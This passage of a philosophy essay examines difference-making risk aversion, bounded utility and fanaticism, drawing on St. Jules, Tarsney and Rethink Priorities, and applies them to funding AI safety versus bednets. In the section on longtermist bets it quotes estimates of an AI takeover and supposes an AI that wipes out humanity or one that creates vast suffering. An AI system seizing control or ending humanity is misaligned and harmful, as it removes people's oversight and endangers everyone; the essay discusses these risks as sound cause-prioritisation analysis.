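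| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A with a benefit of 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Both D and A give an even chance of a tornado, but A makes a difference of +1 in the first state and −1 in the second. If losses count double, A scores (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, while D scores 0 by definition. Adding a benefit of 0.2 to A in both states changes its differences to +1.2 and −0.8, and its score to (1.2 − 1.6)/2 = −0.2. Doing nothing (D) still scores higher, although A now stochastically dominates it. The benefit has to exceed a third of the tornado's damage for A to score higher than D.

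We have no reason to expect more tornadoes from acting than from not acting, so these effects cancel in expected value. They don't cancel under difference-making risk aversion, because the extra tornado and the avoided one occur in different states. Effects on the far future or on wild invertebrates could be much larger than the benefit one is aiming at, and the penalty grows with them. Since nearly every action has such effects, the objection mainly concerns whether to act at all, and less which of two charities to support.

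The third objection is that the view makes it hard to justify changing plans. St. Jules's example is work to change people's diets, which may greatly increase or decrease wild animal populations, with very good or very bad results depending on one's views. Suppose a funder supports such a project, and it is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 of harm. Compared with doing nothing, it scores (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so the funder should not have started. But persuading the funder to stop also scores −5, because compared with letting the project continue, stopping is equally likely to lose 10 units or gain 10. On this view, you should neither start such a project nor stop one. The same applies to your own recurring donations if they will continue unless you step in, and St. Jules thinks this looks like status quo bias.

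### Treating gains and losses alike

One repair measures the difference in both directions. It takes the score of A with D as the default and subtracts the score of D with A as the default:

E[u(A − D)] − E[u(D − A)]

Because D − A is −(A − D), the formula becomes E[g(A − D)], where g(x) = u(x) − u(−x). Since g(−x) = −g(x), a gain and a loss of the same size always cancel. In the tornado case, A now ties with D, and any benefit that is the same in both states makes A better.

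This can remove the risk aversion. If losses count double, g(x) is 3x, and the agent maximizes expected value. If instead u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), then g(x) = e^x − e^(−x), which grows faster and faster as x increases. Saving one life for certain scores 2.35, and a one in ten chance of saving ten scores about 2,203. In general, if u bends more sharply among losses than among gains, measuring both ways makes a cautious agent favor long shots.

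The alternative is to give up concavity and choose an S-shaped function such as the arctangent from the start. It flattens out equally for large gains and large losses. A ties with D in the tornado case, and with the benefit of 0.2, A scores about 0.1 and beats D. Because the function is bounded, it also resists fanaticism and avoids the money pump. St. Jules had suggested this idea to Wilkinson.

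It has drawbacks, though. The agent still picks A in the coin example, with a score of 1.47 against 0.77 for B, and Rio and Renzo still play safe. Flattening the losses also means giving little weight to disasters. If we measure the arctangent in lives, an action with a 99% chance of saving one person and a 1% chance of killing a million scores about 0.76, far above the zero for doing nothing. St. Jules presents the reduced weight on backfire risks as an advantage, and it does prevent paralysis, but few people drawn to difference-making because they fear doing harm would accept this result. Stretching the function helps with any particular case, but some other combination of odds and stakes will recreate the problem.

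### Sorting the states

Another repair keeps the concave function but pairs the outcomes differently. One sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compares the worst with the worst, and so on up to the best. With many possible outcomes, one compares the bottom 1% of A's outcomes with the bottom 1% of D's, then the next 1%, and so on, using ever finer slices. In the tornado case, the sorted outcomes are 0 and 1 for both options, so they tie. In the coin example, they are 0 and 10 for doing nothing, 10 and 20 for A, and 10 and 25 for B, so B wins. An option that stochastically dominates another will always score higher.

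But after sorting, the background matters again. In the die example without the Martians, the safe option wins by 1 to 0.53 with the square root. With the Martians, the sorted differences are 1 on every line for the safe option and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 for the risky one, so the risky option wins. St. Jules notes that one could leave out unaffected beings before sorting, but then the view would violate stochastic dominance again. Sorting therefore leaves the same choice as in the arctangent example.

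Sorting also loses part of the original idea. The difference I make is most naturally the gap between what happens if I act and what would have happened in the same state if I hadn't. Once we pair a world where the coin lands heads with one where it lands tails, we are no longer measuring that gap.

### Choosing another default

The repairs so far still compare every option with a single special one. St. Jules suggests comparing them instead with a random choice, in which each of the n available options has probability 1/n. This is in effect how you would choose if you knew only how many options you had. St. Jules admits that this is contrived, since we nearly always know which option is doing nothing. The philosopher Derek Shiller pointed out that the weights also depend on how options are counted. If pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right are separate options,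 pressing the button gets twice the weight. According to a comment under the essay, if the options are tiny movements and thoughts, a random sequence of them achieves nothing, so the default is in practice inaction again.

One can also use each option as the default in turn and add up the scores. With the formula above, this gives the same ranking as the random default, because an expectation over a random default is the average over all of them. Under both proposals, therefore, adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two, which many decision theorists dislike. In the following example, a fair coin determines the outcomes, losses count double, and each score is the sum over the other options as defaults.

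| Option | Heads | Tails | Score without Third | Score with Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Gamble | 0 | 21 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Third | 11 | 1 | n/a | −23 |

Gamble beats Steady when they are the only options. Adding Third makes Steady win, even though Third ranks far below both. Third does well on heads, where Gamble does badly, so comparing Gamble with Third adds another large loss for Gamble, while Steady is never far behind Third. The ranking changes because each option is judged against the other available options.

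The same can happen if the default is the best or worst available option, since a new option may become the best or worst. A fixed standard, such as the best conceivable outcome, prevents this. But subtracting a constant from every outcome leaves ordinary risk aversion about total value, so the background matters again. Comparing options two at a time, with no baseline, doesn't work either, because Greaves and colleagues point out that risk-averse comparisons of this kind can form a cycle.

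St. Jules doesn't mind a third option's influence if there is an intuitive reason for it, and thinks the random default has one, though not a strong one. St. Jules also suggests first removing any option that another clearly dominates, so that it can't affect the result. That wouldn't help in the example. Neither Gamble nor Steady dominates Third, because Third has a better worst case than Gamble and a better best case than Steady.

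The most cautious proposal rules out an option only if some other option scores at least as well under every default and better under at least one. It rules out neither Steady nor Gamble, because each scores higher than the other when it is itself the default. Proposals that add up the scores do rank the options, but the ranking is not always cautious. When St. Jules compares a sure rescue with a long shot that saves the same expected number of lives, these proposals rank the long shot higher.

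## What the views imply for longtermist bets and AI risk

Work to prevent an AI catastrophe involves two probabilities, and perhaps only one of them is tiny. The first is the probability of the catastrophe itself. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). On these estimates, an AI catastrophe is not a remote possibility.

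The second is the probability that one donor or worker makes the difference, and the worry about fanaticism concerns this probability. In their defence of longtermism, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest, as a cautious estimate, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000. If every dollar has the same effect, $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion, so a risk of 10% becomes 9.99999999%.

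Greaves and MacAskill reply that we act on small chances all the time. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 carries about a one in a million chance of death, yet nobody calls wearing a seatbelt or a helmet fanatical, and they think our chances of affecting the far future are much higher. One objection is that wearing a seatbelt takes almost no sacrifice, whereas fanaticism can require sacrifices of any size. Another is that the risks of driving add up to about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, so it makes sense to treat wearing a seatbelt as a single policy. A longtermist can say the same about donations, which add up across donors. But a commenter on the Forum pointed out that my choice today affects whether I wear a seatbelt tomorrow, while it hardly affects what the rest of humanity spends on AI safety.

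I think the longtermist has the stronger argument here, if only because the commenter's standard would also rule out voting and most activism. The reply doesn't show that fanaticism is right, though, and a real fanatic might not choose AI safety anyway. According to one Forum essay, fanatics should try to multiply universes through quantum events, or convert people to whichever religion is least implausible. A commenter gave the most natural answer, which is that a stable and advanced civilization would be better placed to pursue such possibilities.

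### Small chances and small changes

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that "tiny probability" is the wrong description of these cases. A donation shifts a small amount of probability from extinction to survival, and both outcomes were already fairly likely.

If utility is bounded and humanity will probably survive and flourish, the total value of the world will probably end up close to the ceiling, where saving one more life adds almost nothing. Slightly lowering the risk of extinction can then add more expected utility than saving a few lives. Suppose utility is W/(W + 10¹²), where W is the number of good lives ever lived. Suppose also that W will be 10¹¹ if AI ends humanity, which has a 10% chance of happening, and 10²⁴ if it doesn't. A $10,000 donation can either save 2.5 lives with bednets, at $4,000 each, or lower the AI risk by 1 in 10 billion.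 The bednets add about 2 × 10⁻¹³ to expected utility and the AI donation adds about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, about 440 times as much. If we replace 10¹² with a smaller number, the ratio falls, but never below 40.

These figures are illustrative, and neither Tarsney nor St. Jules gives them. But they suggest that someone who bounds the value of the whole world, as St. Jules does, may have a strong reason to fund AI safety.

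Tarsney also proves that any rule that always favours a sure improvement over a small enough shift in probability produces cyclic preferences. The proof needs only weak assumptions, such as that every outcome could be a little better. Here is a small version of the proof with three equally likely states.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
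| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After trade 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds 1 in every state and then subtracts 4 in one of them. Few people would accept these trades. But with a billion states, each trade adds 1 in every state and imposes a large loss in only one, which has a one in a billion chance of occurring. Someone who always ignores chances that small will accept all billion trades and end up worse off for certain.

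The bounded view of difference-making can fall into this trap with only three states. If the agent treats whatever it currently holds as the default, each trade scores (2 × 0.785 − 1.249)/3, or about 0.107, under the arctangent function. Because that score is positive, the agent makes all three trades and swaps a certain 4 for a certain 3. An agent who looked ahead would stop after the first trade. The result is still awkward for St. Jules, who recommends such functions partly because agents who use them seem less prone to choosing dominated strategies.

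### A sure rescue and a risky one

In a December 2024 essay, St. Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one in a million chance of saving a million lives. Each option saves one life in expectation. If each outcome is scored by the arctangent of the number of lives saved compared with doing nothing, the sure rescue has an expected score of 0.785 and the risky one about 0.0000016, so the sure rescue scores about 500,000 times as high.

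The strength of this argument for bednets over AI safety depends on where the function flattens. With the plain arctangent, saving a dozen people already gives about 95% of the maximum value, which is hard to take seriously as a measure of doing good. If we divide the number of lives by a billion first, the function flattens only near a billion lives, and the sure rescue is better by about one part in three million.

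The same is true of the $10,000 donation. If the function flattens below about 16 billion lives, the bednets are better however many future people are at stake. If it flattens above that, the AI donation is better, provided the future is large enough. Sixteen billion is about twice the world's present population, and I see no reason in the case for bounded utility to put the flattening point above or below it.

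The proposals that use each option as the default in turn can have the opposite effect. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the risky rescue scores about −1.72 against the sure one. The sure rescue scores about −10^434,288 against the risky one, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 999,999 fewer lives than the gamble would have. The risky rescue therefore wins. St. Jules concludes that such views could favour longtermism, and work on invertebrates, even more than maximizing expected value does.

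St. Jules also guesses, without proof, that the risky rescue would be preferred under any increasing concave function if these were the only two options. This guess is wrong. One counterexample is the function u(x) that equals x for losses and ln(1 + x) for gains, which is increasing and concave.

| Comparison | With probability 0.999999 | With probability 0.000001 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rescue, with sure rescue as default | −1 | +999,999 | −1.00 |
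| Sure rescue, with risky rescue as default | +1 | −999,999 | −0.31 |

The middle columns give the difference in lives. The sure rescue now wins. If losses simply count double, the two options tie. The risky rescue wins only if u(x) − u(−x) is more than 999,999 times as large for 999,999 lives as it is for one. The exponential function easily meets this condition, but many risk-averse functions don't, so the support for longtermism depends on a particular and rather extreme attitude to large losses.

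### Side effects and background uncertainty

So far the gamble could only succeed or do nothing. St. Jules also considers a project that usually saves 100 lives, but has a one in a million chance of saving a million more and an equal chance of losing a million. Compared with saving 100 lives for certain, the possible gain and loss are equally large and equally likely, so the two options tie when each is used in turn as the default.

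If inaction is the only default, the risk of backfire gets more weight. Suppose an AI project will probably change nothing, but if it does change something, it has a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 40% chance of causing one just as large. Its expected value is positive, but its score is negative if losses count double. It would then have to be more than twice as likely to help as to harm to beat doing nothing. That is a demanding standard for AI policy. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions bad regulation, conflict between great powers, political polarization and the concentration of power, though its author is still excited to work in the field.

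Ordinary rescues also have side effects, as St. Jules's tornado example showed. Suppose each rescue has unforeseeable effects that are equally likely to be good or bad, with a 50% chance of exceeding a billion lives saved or lost. If these effects follow a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails), averaging the arctangent over them gives almost exactly the same scores as stretching the function until it flattens near a billion lives, and the sure rescue loses its 500,000-fold lead. So if St. Jules is right that butterfly effects can be enormous, the arctangent favours safe bets much less than the simple example suggests.

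Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, makes a related argument about value that our choices don't affect. Suppose you can add 1 unit of value for certain, or V units with probability p. Background value B is uncertain and independent of your choice. The gamble gives at least as high a chance of reaching every total t if

p × P(t − V ≤ B < t) ≥ P(t − 1 ≤ B < t)

for every t. The left side is the chance that the gamble pays off when the prize is needed to reach t. The right side is the chance that the sure unit is just enough. If B is spread widely and evenly, a range V units wide is about V times as likely as a range one unit wide, so the gamble meets the condition when pV is comfortably above 1. Stochastic dominance then requires you to take it, whatever your attitude to risk.

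The argument weakens as p shrinks, because the condition requires that no unit-wide range of background value have a probability above p. For a gamble at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, the background would have to be absurdly uncertain. In another paper, Tarsney concludes that we are probably uncertain enough that even opponents of fanaticism must prioritize existential risk when doing so maximizes expected value. He calls this conclusion "not particularly robust" because other reasonable estimates would reverse it.

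A Forum commenter, apparently St. Jules, doubts that enough of the background is independent. For example, uncertainty about how moral value depends on brain size affects both the value already in the universe and the value at stake in our choice. And if we expect the background to be bad, we should be more pessimistic about whether preventing extinction is good. This seems to me a serious problem for Tarsney's argument, because our deepest uncertainties about value are of this kind. The commenter suggests running simulations to check.

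### Rethink Priorities' models

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, from Rethink Priorities, uses simulations to compare attitudes to risk. Duffy models two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The "risky" project has a larger expected effect than the "conservative" one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The table gives some of the revised results, for existential-risk projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores show the good or harm done per $1,000 spent as powers of ten, so 3 means 1,000 units of good and −3 means 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns.

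| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to uncertain probabilities | Averse to the worst states of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
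| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The second column of scores gives extra weight to the worst differences a project might make, and counts an existential-risk project as a success only if it averts a catastrophe. The third column gives credit for lowering the risk, but gives more weight to pessimistic estimates of how much the project lowers it. The conservative project scores badly in the second column and very well in the third.

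It doesn't take much caution to get the negative results. Suppose you could either save 10 people for certain or gamble on saving 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected value would accept a 1% chance of success, while many people who think of themselves as only mildly cautious would probably ask for 3%. Rethink Priorities finds that if you require at least 3%, none of the existential-risk projects in the study is worth doing under the difference-making model in the table.

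Duffy describes the models as works in progress, and many of their inputs are guesses. The models also don't treat AI separately, so what they imply for a given piece of AI safety work depends on whether it is more like the risky project or the conservative one.

St. Jules appears to have discussed these models with the team in Forum comments. One comment points out that in Duffy's model of aversion to the worst states of the world, those states include only malaria, existential risk, hens and shrimp, which may limit what we can conclude from the results. In another thread, a member of the team explained that they preferred ignoring low probabilities to bounding utility, partly because a bound seemed to conflict with theories of value. The reply was that there is probably no conflict, since a bounded utility function can rank all certain outcomes just as total welfare does and differ only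 in how it ranks gambles.

### Unknown paths and cluelessness

In a note from March 2020, St. Jules raised a more basic doubt about estimates of this kind. If an action could plausibly improve the far future by one path, there will usually be other paths that nobody has thought of, some with the opposite effect. The longer the known path is, the more of these there will be. St. Jules thought they should shrink our estimate of the effect, even if we have measured every step of the known path. St. Jules applied this to "speculative longtermist causes", but admitted to not having studied the case for them closely.

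Whether the estimate should shrink depends on one's attitude to risk. Suppose an action has a known benefit of 1 and unknown effects that are equally likely to add or subtract 10. The expected value is still 1. If losses count double, the score falls from 1 to (11 − 18)/2 = −3.5. If the score is the expected arctangent of the outcome, it falls from 0.785 to 0.010. People who maximize expected value therefore need another reason to discount the known path, such as evidence that interventions tend to disrupt systems that already work well. St. Jules mentions this possibility, but it needs defending case by case.

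In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks...* (2021), St. Jules applies similar doubts to AI, asking about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that wiped us out and had no interest in consciousness might leave a universe with little suffering. An AI closer to human values would be more likely to create huge numbers of sentient beings, who could suffer if something then went badly wrong. Safety work that prevents extinction might therefore increase s-risks. This argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, and it matters most to people who, like St. Jules, give special weight to suffering.

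The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that building AI is like throwing darts. He argued that nearly everyone building AI will try to make it do what people want, so we will hit the board anyway, and better aim brings us closer to the bullseye. St. Jules wasn't convinced, because a near miss might be worse than a wide one. Byrnes also argued that some safety research, such as working out what happens if a stray cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's goals, helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any. St. Jules answered that even this isn't clearly good in expectation if one is uncertain enough. He said he was "(more) clueless about basically every intervention now" and was looking to portfolios and hedging.

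Byrnes seems right that a vague possibility of harm shouldn't cancel a clear benefit. But St. Jules's worry about s-risks is more specific, and Byrnes accepts that trying to give an AI human values in full carries some dangers that other approaches avoid.

Another Forum answer, apparently also by St. Jules, expresses doubt that AI safety work achieves much or does more good than harm. It mentions a false sense of security, publications that speed up AI development, and the danger of slowing down only the countries that care most about safety. It is more favorable to work on cooperation. Someone could share these doubts about the effects of AI safety work and still fully accept fanaticism.

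However, cluelessness can extend to every choice. In August 2020, St. Jules discussed a rule that rejects an option only if it is worse than another on some plausible model of the world and better on none. Once the models include effects on the far future, the rule rejects almost no options. In more recent comments, St. Jules asked a defender of a similar approach whether it ever recommends anything, even thinking a bit longer about backfire risks or not kicking a puppy when nobody would know. If a theory practically never guides action, St. Jules would "just move onto other theories that could be action-guiding".

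One way to do this is bracketing, which sets aside the effects one is clueless about and decides based on the rest. For a donor who is clueless about AI's far future, bracketing might favour funding bednets or hen welfare. It might also favour AI safety work for the sake of people alive now, if Christiano's estimates are roughly right and the work is more likely to help them than to harm them. St. Jules doesn't draw either inference in these comments.
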